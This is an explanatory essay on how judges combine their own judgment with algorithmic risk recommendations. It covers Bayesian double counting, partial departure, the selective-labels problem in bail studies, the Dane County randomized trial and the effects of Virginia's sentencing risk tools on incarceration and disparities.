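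Agreement with the algorithm can also mislead a judge. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. After one warning, the chance of disease is 6.5%, and after two independent warnings it is 83%. But if the second warning only repeats the evidence behind the first, the chance is still 6.5%. A judge who is alarmed by the burglar's two thefts, and then sees a high score based largely on those thefts, may take the score as confirmation and go above the recommended sentence.

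Amin and colleagues measure overlap as the share of the system's information that the person already has. They then study a person who ignores the overlap and treats the system's advice as new evidence. If the overlap is small, the advice still improves decisions. If it is moderate, advice from a weak system makes decisions worse than no advice, and only a much better system can make up for the double counting. If it is large, the best arrangement is always for either the person or the system to decide alone.

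The judge's file normally contains every fact used in the scoring instruments that most courts use, so the overlap is nearly complete. If people combined their own facts perfectly, as the model assumes, such a score would be worthless to a judge. The experiments on predicting reoffending contradict that assumption. A score can therefore still help by weighting familiar facts properly, as long as the judge uses it in place of a first impression of those facts, because adding it to that impression counts them twice.

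### Departing part of the way

A judge choosing the length of a sentence can do more than follow or reject a recommendation. Suppose an algorithm's recommendations are right on average but miss real differences between cases, and these differences have a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of 3 months. The judge can detect the differences, but with an error that has a standard deviation of 4 months.

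Always following the recommendation gives a mean squared error of 3², or 9. Acting fully on the judge's hunch gives 4², or 16, so it makes the sentences worse even though the hunch contains real information. The best policy is to act on part of the hunch. In the model of Amin and colleagues, the ideal decision-maker weights each source of information by its precision, which is one divided by its squared error. Here the judge would act on 9/(9 + 16), or 36%, of the hunch, which reduces the mean squared error to 5.76. The typical error is then 2.4 months, compared with 3 for the recommendation and 4 for the hunch.

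If the recommendation for the burglar is 16 months and the judge thinks this is 5 months too long, the judge should take off only 1.8 months. The reduction is smaller than 5 months because a strong feeling that a case is different usually comes partly from a real difference and partly from error.

The table shows what happens as the judge acts on more of the hunch. The last column gives the average gap between the sentences that two offenders who deserve the same sentence would get from different judges. It assumes that the judges' errors follow a bell curve.

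| Share of the hunch acted on | Error from differences still missed | Error the judge adds | Total squared error | Average gap between like offenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.00 | 0 | 9.00 | 0 months |
| 36% | 3.69 | 2.07 | 5.76 | 1.6 months |
| 50% | 2.25 | 4.00 | 6.25 | 2.3 months |
| 72% | 0.71 | 8.29 | 9.00 | 3.2 months |
| 100% | 0 | 16.00 | 16.00 | 4.5 months |

A judge can improve on the recommendation without finding the exact percentage, because any departure of less than 72% of the hunch helps. Departing by half the hunch works almost as well as the ideal. Dawes and colleagues mention a business study that reached a similar conclusion from data, recommending "50% model and 50% manager" because the managers had information that the model lacked.

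How much of the hunch a judge should act on depends on how reliable it is. If the judge's error were only 1 month, perhaps because the difference rests on a well-documented fact, the judge should act on 90% of it. If the hunch were a vague impression with an error of 9 months, the judge should act on only 10%. Judges rarely get the feedback they would need to know how large their error is.

This reasoning also assumes that the recommendation is right on average. If it is 4 months too long for every burglar, a judge who regularly takes off 4 months is correcting an error, and somebody should repair the system. It also assumes that the judge's hunch is about something the recommendation doesn't already reflect. If the judge takes time off for an early guilty plea that the system has already counted, even a partial departure makes the sentence worse.

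Partial departure is not always possible. A judge choosing between prison and probation cannot move 36% of the way from one to the other, so the decision again depends on whether the evidence takes the case past the threshold.

### Noise and disparity

Suppose two burglars have the same record and committed the same crime, and both deserve 16 months. One judge gives the first man 20 months, and another gives the second man 12. Both sentences are wrong by four months, and the first man serves eight months more than the second for no reason connected with either of them. An audit that looked only at averages would show no bias, because the average sentence is still 16 months.

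This is noise, and it can arise even when each judge is consistent. If one judge always added 4 months and another always took 4 off, a burglar's sentence would depend on which courtroom he was sent to.

Following the recommendation removes this disparity but causes a different one, since offenders who differ in ways the system misses receive the same sentence. In the example, two offenders with the same recommendation deserve sentences that differ by 3.4 months on average. Judges who act fully on their hunches recognise such differences, but they also create an average gap of 4.5 months between offenders who deserve the same sentence. Acting on 36% of the hunch keeps that gap to 1.6 months. A court that cares especially about treating like cases alike might want judges to act on less than 36% and accept a somewhat larger total error.

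Dawes and colleagues propose adding private information to the formula so that it can be used with less noise. Even a subjective impression, such as how much an interviewer likes someone, can be an input. If judges believe that a new job makes burglars less likely to reoffend, the court can record which burglars have one and check whether they reoffend less. If the judges are right, every burglar with a new job gets the same adjustment, whichever judge hears the case. This works for facts that recur, but not for a man who was paralysed last week, because there will never be enough cases like his to study.

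### Error compared with what?

All of these calculations measure error as distance from the correct answer. A prediction of reoffending has a correct answer in principle, because the person either commits another offence or doesn't, but courts learn only about the offences that police detect. Researchers can therefore try to measure how good judges' departures from risk predictions are, and some have done so for bail.

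The 3 months in the example is the typical gap between the recommended sentence and the correct one. No court could calculate it from its records, because nobody can observe the correct length of a sentence. A court could measure how much its judges differ on identical files, but that would not show how much of the difference is error. If one judge gives a burglar 12 months and another gives him 20 because they disagree about what burglary deserves, then under the model at least one of them is mistaken. Whether that is true is a question about punishment, which cannot be settled with statistics.

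## Are judges' departures from bail recommendations accurate?

Research on bail comes closest to the test Meehl wanted, a count of how often people who overrule a formula turn out to be right. In one large American city, about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they departed from it. But in a Wisconsin county, the recommendation on its own did worse than the official who was free to ignore it. Both results can be right, and the explanation starts with how researchers account for the people whom judges kept in jail.

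### The people nobody can check

Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 60 miss court or are charged with a new crime. An algorithm would also have released 60 people, but only 45 of the same ones, including 7 of those 12. The judge kept the other 15 people on the algorithm's list in jail for the whole period.

The judge's failure rate is 20%. The algorithm's could be anywhere from 12%, if all 15 would have behaved, to 37%, if none would have. The algorithm did better than the judge only if fewer than 5 of the 15 would have got into trouble, which nobody can observe.

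Assuming that the 15 would have behaved like released people with the same scores does not solve this selective labels problem, because it assumes that the judge had no useful private information, which is what the study is meant to test. If one in five of those released people got into trouble, the assumption implies that 3 of the 15 would have too, giving the algorithm a failure rate of 17%, lower than the judge's. But the judge may have jailed the 15 because of something the score left out, such as threats to a witness, and 8 of them might have offended. The algorithm's rate would then be 25%, and the judge would have been right to depart.

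Real data can be just as inconclusive. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Under the two extreme assumptions, that every detained defendant would have behaved well if released and that every one would have offended, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

A better solution is to use court scheduling. In many courts, cases are assigned to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Lenient judges release some of the kinds of people strict judges would have jailed, and researchers can see what those people did after release. The other solution, which the Wisconsin researchers used, is to run an experiment that randomizes whether the judge sees the recommendation.

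### Judges working without a recommendation

The bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), mentioned earlier, relied on differences in leniency between judges. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the researchers trained an algorithm that builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the mistakes of those before it, and then simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. Even the most lenient judges jailed some defendants, so the researchers could not observe how those defendants would have behaved if released. For these defendants, they repeated the simulation under several assumptions about how much information the judges had that the algorithm lacked.

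In the simulation, releasing people in the algorithm's order could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court. The judges never saw this algorithm, so the study compares it with unaided judgment and doesn't directly test overrides. In a real court, judges would still make the final decision, so some of the gain would presumably disappear.

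Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Strict judges jailed additional defendants from across the risk range, rather than just the next riskiest. Much of the error came from how judges treated the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people charged with minor offenses and jail low-risk people facing serious charges. The charge is the most vivid fact in the file, and judges seem to have given it more weight than its predictive value justified.

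Judges might have made these choices deliberately, for example by releasing a risky defendant so that he could keep his job. Kleinberg and colleagues allowed for some such aims, including concern for employment and marriage, and the gains remained. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about the judges' aims and still found that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes about risk. That figure is a minimum, so the other 80% did not necessarily forecast well.

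Rambachan also found that letting an algorithm make only the decisions in which judges made systematic mistakes would have improved on judges alone. Whether letting it make every decision would have done so depended on how one weighs needless detention against misconduct.

### How to grade an override

The judges Angelova and colleagues studied did receive a recommendation. The city had used a risk assessment tool since the mid-2000s, and its developers had tested it on local defendants and updated it several times. The tool adds up points for age, criminal history and current charges, and converts the total into scores from 1 to 6. It recommends detention for defendants with the top score for new crime, who made up about 16% of cases. The data cover 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020.

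Judges departed from the recommendation in 18% of cases. They jailed 12% of the people the tool recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

Some overrides reflect only a different view of how much risk justifies jail, which later events cannot prove wrong. To exclude these from the measure of accuracy, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compare that group with the 80% who had the lowest risk scores. A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm's designers but ranks defendants' risk in the same order as the algorithm will match it exactly, so a judge who does better or worse must be ranking defendants differently.

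The judge's failure rate comes directly from the records and is the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again before their case ended, which the researchers call misconduct. The algorithm's failure rate has to be estimated, because some of the 80% of defendants it would release were in jail. The researchers took everyone below a given score and plotted a point for each judge, showing the share of these people the judge released and the share of those released who then committed misconduct. When a judge released nearly everyone in the group, almost all the outcomes were observed. The researchers fitted a line through the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate for the whole group, including the people who were in jail.

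For example, the tool recommended releasing 84.5% of defendants, and the line gives a misconduct rate of 13.8% for that group. A judge who also released 84.5% but had a misconduct rate of 17% would be 3.2 percentage points worse than the algorithm. The researchers repeated this for other score cutoffs to get an algorithmic benchmark for every judge's release rate. They then adjusted for judges with few cases, who might have looked good or bad by luck.

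On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate in the *Review of Economic Studies* that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. If the algorithm had chosen which defendants to release, without changing the number released, the city would have had about 300 fewer incidents of misconduct a year.

A more widely noticed estimate is that about 69% of judges did worse than a lottery would have done at the same release rate. This estimate is much less certain than the 90% figure, with a standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) of 14 points rather than 6. It is based on the finding that 15.9% of the defendants judges released went on to misbehave, while an estimated 14.7% of all defendants, including those jailed, would have done so if released. This implies that the jailed defendants were,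 if anything, less likely to misbehave than the released ones.

Releasing every defendant would have lowered the misconduct rate from 15.9% to 14.7% but increased the number of defendants who committed misconduct. Judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and about 13 of those committed misconduct. If judges had released all 100, about 15 would have.

The line through the points is the most obvious target for criticism, since it estimates how people who were never released would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues also tried extending it only as far as the most lenient judge and assuming the outcome most favourable to judges for the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. They also checked whether judges were giving up accuracy on missed court dates to prevent violence. The results were similar when they counted only violent arrests, and 91% of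 judges did worse than the algorithm when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

The estimates measure a judge's release decisions as a whole, so a judge who did worse than the algorithm overall may still have been right to depart from it in some cases, such as that of a defendant who had threatened a witness. A more sophisticated algorithm would have made little difference. A machine-learning model built from the same facts outperformed the points-based tool by 0.4 percentage points, compared with the 2.4 points lost through overrides.

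### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, at similar scores and for defendants with similar recorded facts. Experience, political affiliation, a law degree and time as a prosecutor made no detectable difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, and this was the only trait with a statistically significant link to performance.

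Luck does not explain much of the gap either. Angelova and colleagues divided each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. After allowing for statistical noise, judges' results in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64.

The better judges differed from the weaker ones in their use of private information, which the tool did not have. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the tool. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the tool. But the better judges outperformed their model, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. Kleinberg and colleagues had found that a model of judges' decisions outperformed the judges themselves. That held here for most judges, but not for the better minority.

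The private information judges had in this court, beyond the score, was a page of further details, such as a description of the charge, an address, a telephone number or the lack of one, and sometimes a pretrial officer's warning that the defendant might harm somebody. Judges generally decided before the hearing, from a written report. The defendant then appeared by video for less than five minutes, usually with no prosecutor present, and the judge typically asked nothing. Judges therefore rarely relied on cues such as remorse in a defendant's face.

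The weaker judges were more likely than the better ones to jail people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact did much to predict misconduct. They were also more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult and people the officer had warned about, although both facts predicted misconduct. A judge who never sees the figures has little chance of learning that an out-of-state address is a plausible but poor reason to expect a missed court date.

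The groups set different conditions too. At the same risk score, weaker judges were 10 percentage points more likely to require money bail. The better judges made more use of supervision, orders to stay away from a victim, and conditions concerning drugs and alcohol. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, addiction and what the defendant could afford, and less to demographics such as race. The difference in conditions complicates the claim that the better judges are better forecasters. If a treatment order keeps someone out of trouble, the judge appears to have predicted good behaviour that the order helped cause.

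The data are too noisy to identify the top 10% of judges individually, so for these comparisons the researchers put a judge in the "better" group unless there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm. The group therefore probably includes some judges who did worse than the algorithm. As a whole, though, the group reduced misconduct by 1.5 points compared with the algorithm, while the other judges raised it by 3.5 points.

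The clearest evidence of noise is how judges reacted after hearing the case of someone accused of committing a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Their release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, then returned to normal. Such cases are rare, and usually a different judge had released the accused, so judges could learn almost nothing from them about the next defendant.

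The drop came from the weaker judges, whose release rate fell by 5.6 points while the better judges' rate barely changed. The extra people detained that week because of a crime they had nothing to do with were mostly people whom the tool recommended releasing. The fall was 10 points for non-white defendants and under 1 point for white defendants. Misconduct among those released hardly changed, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small benefit.

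### A trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes Madison, tested a bail recommendation by showing it to officials in only some cases. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor tool described earlier, for people appearing in court after an arrest. A local formula turned the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the person go on a promise to return. The official deciding bail received a printout with the recommendation only if the case number was even.

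*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analyses 1,891 cases from the first year, counting only each person's first arrest in the study. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly updated version of the same data. The counts below come from the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues, with percentages of each group in brackets.

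| | Tool recommends signature bond | Tool recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation hidden (943 cases)** | | |
| Official orders signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 195 (20.7%) |
| Official orders cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 149 (15.8%) |
| **Recommendation shown (948 cases)** | | |
| Official orders signature bond | 543 (57.3%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Official orders cash bail | 70 (7.4%) | 173 (18.2%) |

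Judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when it was hidden from them and in 24% when it was shown. Only the 24% were departures, because judges can't depart from advice they haven't seen. Showing the recommendation shifted about one decision in eighteen towards the tool's advice.

Most departures were towards leniency. The official ordered a signature bond 48% of the time when the printout recommended cash bail, and demanded cash 11% of the time when it recommended a signature bond. These rates are close to the 54% and 12% in the mid-Atlantic city. Showing the printout slightly changed who received signature bonds, but it did not make decisions harsher or milder overall, since each group received 705 of them.

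### Did the printout improve the decisions?

Here a false negative is a signature bond followed by a new offence, and a false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have committed a new offence without it. The records show only the false negatives, but random assignment makes it possible to measure the change in both.

Imai and colleagues counted false negatives, meaning people who received a signature bond and went on to a new offence. These people made up 22.4% of cases (211 of 943) when the printout was hidden and 21.3% (202 of 948) when it was shown, a fall of about 1 point. People who received a signature bond and stayed out of trouble made up 52.4% of the hidden group and 53.1% of the shown group. Because cases were randomly assigned, the share of people who would behave well on a signature bond should be the same in both groups. If 0.7 points more of them received one in the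 shown group, then 0.7 points fewer must have faced needless bail, and this can be calculated without identifying them.

Together, these differences amount to 1.7 percentage points fewer mistakes, which could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined version of this calculation and also found no significant improvement. However, the margin of error on the raw counts is about 7 points in either direction, so a modest benefit or harm could have gone undetected.

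Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the recommendation alone had decided every case. The trial did not test this, so they could only calculate a range of possible answers. The tool alone would clearly have produced more false positives than the official did, with no significant difference in false negatives. A language model given the same facts was also too harsh. Whether the tool is worse overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The official was better if a needless demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new offence. The results are inconclusive at lower ratios, and they did not favour the tool at any ratio the researchers tried.

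### One official, and a tool that sorted people poorly

A single court commissioner, Jason Hanson, conducted the "overwhelming majority" of the hearings in the Dane County trial, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020). The result therefore largely reflects his decisions. If 10% of officials can beat an algorithm, he may be one of them, and the trial can't show how well his colleagues elsewhere would do.

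He also read the printout selectively. He looked first at the score for missing court and the facts behind it, then at whether another case was pending, which the prosecutor did not always know. He paid little attention to the warning flag for violence or to the recommendation itself, which he suspected was based more on a hurried local debate than on evidence. As the study went on, he felt increasingly able to guess the scores in cases where he had no printout. To the extent that he guessed right, the tool was also influencing those cases, so the trial would understate its effect.

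Hanson called it the best tool he had and believed it improved his decisions. He told a researcher he would be "astonished" if it turned out to make no difference to the outcomes.

In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) analysed the full 30 months of data, with a two-year follow-up, and found no significant difference in outcomes. Decisions had again moved towards the tool's advice. For example, among people with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, 45% got a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it was not. But 28% of people in cases with the printout had a new offence, compared with 27% in cases without it. Missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

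Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations as best guesses. One is that the tool was poor at distinguishing between Dane County's defendants, since people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. The other is that cash bail made little difference to defendants' behaviour. By their estimate, only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, even a perfect forecast could have prevented very little misbehaviour.

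The printout may have had benefits that these outcomes do not measure. In the first year's data, Greiner and colleagues found that bail decisions varied noticeably less when the printout was available. They did not establish that the variation it removed was noise, and some of it could have reflected real differences between defendants. Still, such tools are meant partly to make decisions more consistent, and a court could value that even if crime did not fall.

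The same Harvard research group has set up similar trials elsewhere, including in Polk and Linn counties in Iowa, and planned to examine whether its two explanations hold there. Results from several courts and judges would make it much easier to separate the effect of the tool from the habits of one commissioner.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from where each study sets the threshold between release and detention. Angelova and colleagues had the algorithm release exactly as many people as the judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues used Dane County's actual recommendations, which called for cash bail in 36% of cases, while the commissioner imposed it in about 25%. Recommending bail more often nearly always means recommending it unnecessarily more often. The extra false positives are a fair criticism of the county's recommendations, but they don't show that the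 commissioner was better at telling risky people from safe ones. A version of the tool with a higher threshold for recommending bail might have matched or beaten him.

The tools also differ. The mid-Atlantic city's was local and regularly updated, and Kleinberg and colleagues built theirs from the data of the courts they were studying. Dane County used a national tool that seems to have fitted its defendants badly. Overriding a weak forecast loses less accuracy than overriding a good one, and a judge with any useful information is more likely to improve on the weak one.

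The Dane County commissioner also had more information than the mid-Atlantic judges. His hearings lasted only three to seven minutes, but the defendant was in the room, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer both spoke, and he had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. He often asked the lawyers to explain why they disagreed with the printout. The mid-Atlantic judges had a report and a video link. With so little information that the algorithm lacked, they had fewer good reasons to depart from its recommendations, yet they did so in 18% of cases.

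The studies define failure differently. Kleinberg and colleagues looked mainly at missed court dates, Angelova and colleagues looked at missed dates or new arrests, and the Dane County figures given here cover new offences. In the mid-Atlantic data, the results held for each kind of misconduct separately. The choice of outcome could matter more in Dane County, because Wisconsin law ties the amount of bail to making sure the defendant returns to court. A commissioner who is mainly trying to prevent missed court dates may not look skilled when researchers count new offences.

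### From bail to sentencing

Angelova and colleagues warn that their method does not transfer easily to sentencing, where judges have several lawful aims. For example, a judge might imprison a low-risk burglar because the crime deserved it. If that moved a riskier person ahead of him in the order of release, the method would count the decision as an error, no matter how well the judge had predicted both people's behaviour.

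The selective labels problem takes a different form in sentencing. Researchers can see whether someone reoffends after serving three years in prison, but by then he is three years older and prison may have changed him for better or worse. His record after release therefore does not show what he would have done on probation. Comparing strict and lenient judges can still help if the court assigns cases at random and researchers follow people for long enough.

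The findings about how judges handle information are more likely to apply to sentencing. An out-of-state address is no more predictive at a sentencing hearing than at a bail hearing. A judge who jails more people in the days after a shocking case at the bail court could well pass harsher sentences after one too, and the effect on defendants might last for years instead of weeks. This is an inference, since none of these studies observed a sentencing hearing.

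Sentencing judges can read a probation officer's report, hear full argument about the offender's life, and take longer than five minutes. This should give them more useful private information than the mid-Atlantic bail judges had, but it also gives them more chances to be swayed by irrelevant details. They are no more likely than the bail judges to find out afterwards which details mattered.

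## What happened at sentencing when Virginia's judges were free to depart?

In 2002 Virginia gave judges across the state a risk assessment tool for sentencing nonviolent felons and left them free to ignore it. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response, but with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. Judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggests that they had aims other than preventing crime. So Stevenson and Doleac, unlike the researchers who studied bail, had to work out what the judges were trying to do.

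### A tick on the cover sheet

In 1994 Virginia's legislature abolished parole, required felons to serve at least 85% of their sentences, and lengthened sentences for violent crime. It then needed to free up prison beds. According to *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal *Judicature*, legislators turned to risk assessment to keep the prison system from collapsing financially. They set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and asked the new Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission for a tool to identify the safest ones.

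The commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders to see which facts predicted a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community. Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 working paper, an earlier version of the article, lists the facts the commission chose: the type of offence, any additional offences, sex, age, employment, marital status, recent arrests or confinement, previous felony convictions and previous imprisonment as an adult. The score is a sum of points, in which being under 30 adds 13 and five or more previous terms of imprisonment add only 9.

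After conviction, a probation officer or prosecutor fills in the worksheet and, if the score is below the cutoff, ticks a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet, just under the sentence range recommended by the state's guidelines. The commission set the cutoff to select the 25% of offenders with the lowest scores, and raised it by three points in July 2004. Judges can find the score itself further back in the worksheets, but the worksheets don't include a probability of reoffending.

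If the guidelines recommend prison, meaning more than 12 months, diversion means probation or a shorter term in a local jail. If they recommend jail, it means probation or another penalty without custody. Only people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud who have no violent convictions are eligible. The 22-year-old burglar from the earlier examples would not have received a score, because burglary is not an eligible offence. If he had stolen the laptop from a shop, he might have received one, which would have included 13 points for his age.

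Judges who sentence outside the guideline range must explain why in writing. A tick adds diversion to the original range, so a judge who ignores it and imposes the usual prison term is still complying with the guidelines and does not have to give a reason.

The decision was also not always the judge's alone. Almost nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, often with a sentence that the prosecutor and defence had already agreed. Prosecutors could see the risk result while negotiating, although Garrett and Monahan (2018) found in *Judging Risk* that they often did not consider it. Some of the departures that the data attribute to judges must therefore have come from prosecutors' plea bargains.

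### People on either side of the cutoff

In the working paper's data, 44% of the people with a tick received diversion, compared with 16% of those without one. The tick may not have caused the difference, since people with low scores tend to have shorter records and might have received lighter sentences anyway.

To isolate the tick's effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared people who scored just below and just above the cutoff. A difference of a point or two should barely change how a judge sees a case, except that at the cutoff it determines whether the box is ticked. The method, called regression discontinuity, fits a line to the sentences on each side of the cutoff and measures the jump between the lines at that point. It would fail if officials had adjusted scores to get the result they wanted, because people on the two sides would then differ in other ways too. The researchers looked for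 jumps in age, sex, race, offence, recent convictions and recommended sentence, and found none.

According to the working paper, a tick reduced the chance of incarceration by 6 percentage points and the length of sentences by about 23%. The published article's *Online Appendix* (2023) gives a similar figure for length and also reports a reduction of about 1.75 months, where the average sentence was just under 11 months. The margin of error runs from almost no reduction to more than three months.

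So judges noticed the tick, but in most cases they did not follow the recommendation. In Garrett and Monahan's data on 8,443 eligible offenders, 40% counted as low risk, and 42% of those received an alternative sentence, usually time in a local jail instead of state prison. In a 2018 policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac found that the strictest Virginia judges diverted about 20% of low-risk offenders and the most lenient almost 70%.

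The tick's influence also faded. In the working paper, the jump was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. Judges diverted 45% to 50% of low-risk offenders in the early years and 35% to 40% in the later ones. The figures of 6 points and 23% describe the tool's effect when judges were paying it the most attention.

### Before and after the tool arrived

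The comparison at the cutoff cannot show whether the tool reduced incarceration overall, so Stevenson and Doleac compared the change among eligible defendants with the change among ineligible ones, a method called difference-in-differences. If incarceration fell from 80% to 77% among eligible defendants and from 75% to 74% among the rest, the method would attribute a fall of 2 percentage points to the tool, because the other point probably would have happened without it. The method assumes that incarceration in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the tool, and there was no sign of the groups diverging before the reform.

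Stevenson and Doleac report the results for 64,675 defendants sentenced between July 2000 and June 2004. The incarceration rate among eligible defendants rose by 1 percentage point relative to the others, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.7 to a rise of 2.7. Sentences became about 4% longer, which could also be due to chance. The tool clearly did not free many prison beds.

New felony convictions within three years of sentencing rose by 0.8 points. This rise could also be due to chance, but the margin of error excludes a fall of more than about 0.3 points. When the researchers counted three years from release instead, reconvictions rose by a statistically significant 1.6 points, though most other measures showed no clear change. The working paper showed a faint sign of fewer new charges after five to seven years, but the published figures do not.

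A tick could shorten sentences at the cutoff without reducing incarceration overall because judges became harsher towards people who did not get one. The working paper estimates that sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the highest fifth. The legislature had designed the tick only to recommend leniency, but judges seem to have counted an empty box against the defendant, even though the official recommendation for that person had not changed.

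Imprisoning high scorers in place of low scorers should still have prevented some crime, though probably not much. In the working paper, among people who avoided custody, the highest-scoring tenth reoffended at a rate about 14 percentage points above the lowest-scoring tenth. Suppose that, for every 100 defendants, judges incarcerated three more people from the riskiest group and three fewer from the safest. Even if prison prevented every offence these people would have committed in the next three years, there would be only about 0.4 fewer reoffenders per 100 defendants. The study can only just rule out a fall of that size. A response this small was unlikely to produce gains as large as those Kleinberg and colleagues simulated for bail.

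The working paper's evidence suggests that prison did not cancel out the crime it prevented by making high-risk people more likely to offend after release. People just above the cutoff, who were more likely to be in custody, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years and 6 points less likely within seven. The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. An 8-point fall is large for a 6-point rise in incarceration, even with longer sentences, and the researchers found no significant effect on new felony convictions.

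### A tool that could only raise sentences

Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders, in use statewide since July 2001, had the opposite purpose. The commission built it from the records of 579 offenders to predict a new arrest for a sex offence or another crime against a person. Its inputs include age, education, employment, the offender's relationship with the victim, and where the offence happened. The top of the recommended range rises by 50%, 100% or 300%, depending on which of three cutoffs the score passes, but a low score does not lead to a recommendation of leniency.

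Judges used the extra latitude. In the working paper, offenders just above the first cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail than those just below it, and their sentences were 34% longer. But after Virginia adopted the tool, the overall incarceration rate for people convicted of rape fell by 5 percentage points and their sentences became about 24% shorter, because reductions for people with low scores outweighed increases for people with high ones.

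Stevenson and Doleac (2023) report in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing* that sentences for sexual assault rose sharply. The reform had also raised the bottom of the recommended range for sexual assault, which made it harder for judges to be lenient. It had not raised the bottom of the range for rape.

Stevenson and Doleac suggest that rape sentences fell because a low score gives the judge a second opinion to point to if the offender commits another crime. Several judges told them as much. Judges can lose their jobs over lenient sentences, as Aaron Persky did when California voters recalled him after he sentenced a Stanford student in 2016 to six months for sexual assault. Stevenson and Doleac doubt the alternative explanation, that judges learned from the tool that these offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, because the score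 only ranks offenders against one another and gives no rate of reoffending. The sample was small, and they did not study reoffending, since most of the offenders were still in prison when the follow-up ended.

### Whom the judges spared

The clearest pattern in the nonviolent cases concerns age. In the working paper, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence, whether or not they had a tick.

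The published appendix measures departures by sentence length instead. The table gives approximate percentages calculated from its estimates. Each row compares defendants with the same risk score, recommended sentence and judge, and adjusts for a second risk score that the researchers built from more facts, including race.

| Defendant | Difference in sentence length |
|---|---|
| Under 23, compared with older | 23% shorter |
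| Female, compared with male | 12% shorter |
| Married, compared with unmarried | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed, compared with employed | 7% shorter |
| Black, compared with non-Black | 13% longer |

Leniency towards young people, women and the unemployed could be a form of mercy. A judge may think a 20-year-old is less to blame, worry about separating a mother from her children, or sympathise with someone who stole because he had no income. The result for married defendants is harder to explain as mercy, unless judges were thinking of their families.

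Part of the age gap may reflect differences in criminal records rather than leniency toward young people. If a 22-year-old and a 40-year-old have the same score, the younger man has more points for age, so he must have fewer for other things, such as earlier imprisonment. A judge who looked mainly at criminal records would still give him the shorter sentence, even without considering his youth. Comparing people with the same recommended sentence removes some of this difference, because the guidelines also count the record, but perhaps not all of it.

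Even so, courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. Stevenson and Slobogin point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* that youth raises the risk of reoffending but also reduces blame. Like most such tools, Virginia's counts only the risk. According to the Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018), Stevenson and Slobogin found that 18-year-olds scored on average twice as high as 40-year-olds on the COMPAS violence scale. Seven other public tools gave youth at least as much weight as criminal history.

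Judges reduced the score's effect on young defendants but did not eliminate it. After courts began using the tool, incarceration of defendants under 23 rose by about 4 points relative to older defendants, and their sentences grew about 12% longer.

### Race, jobs and marriage

Race was not an input, but several of the inputs were correlated with it. In the working paper, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to count as low risk than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. Earlier imprisonment contributed most to the gap in scores, followed by employment, sex and marital status. People don't deserve punishment for being unemployed or unmarried, and these inputs are among the most controversial in risk assessment.

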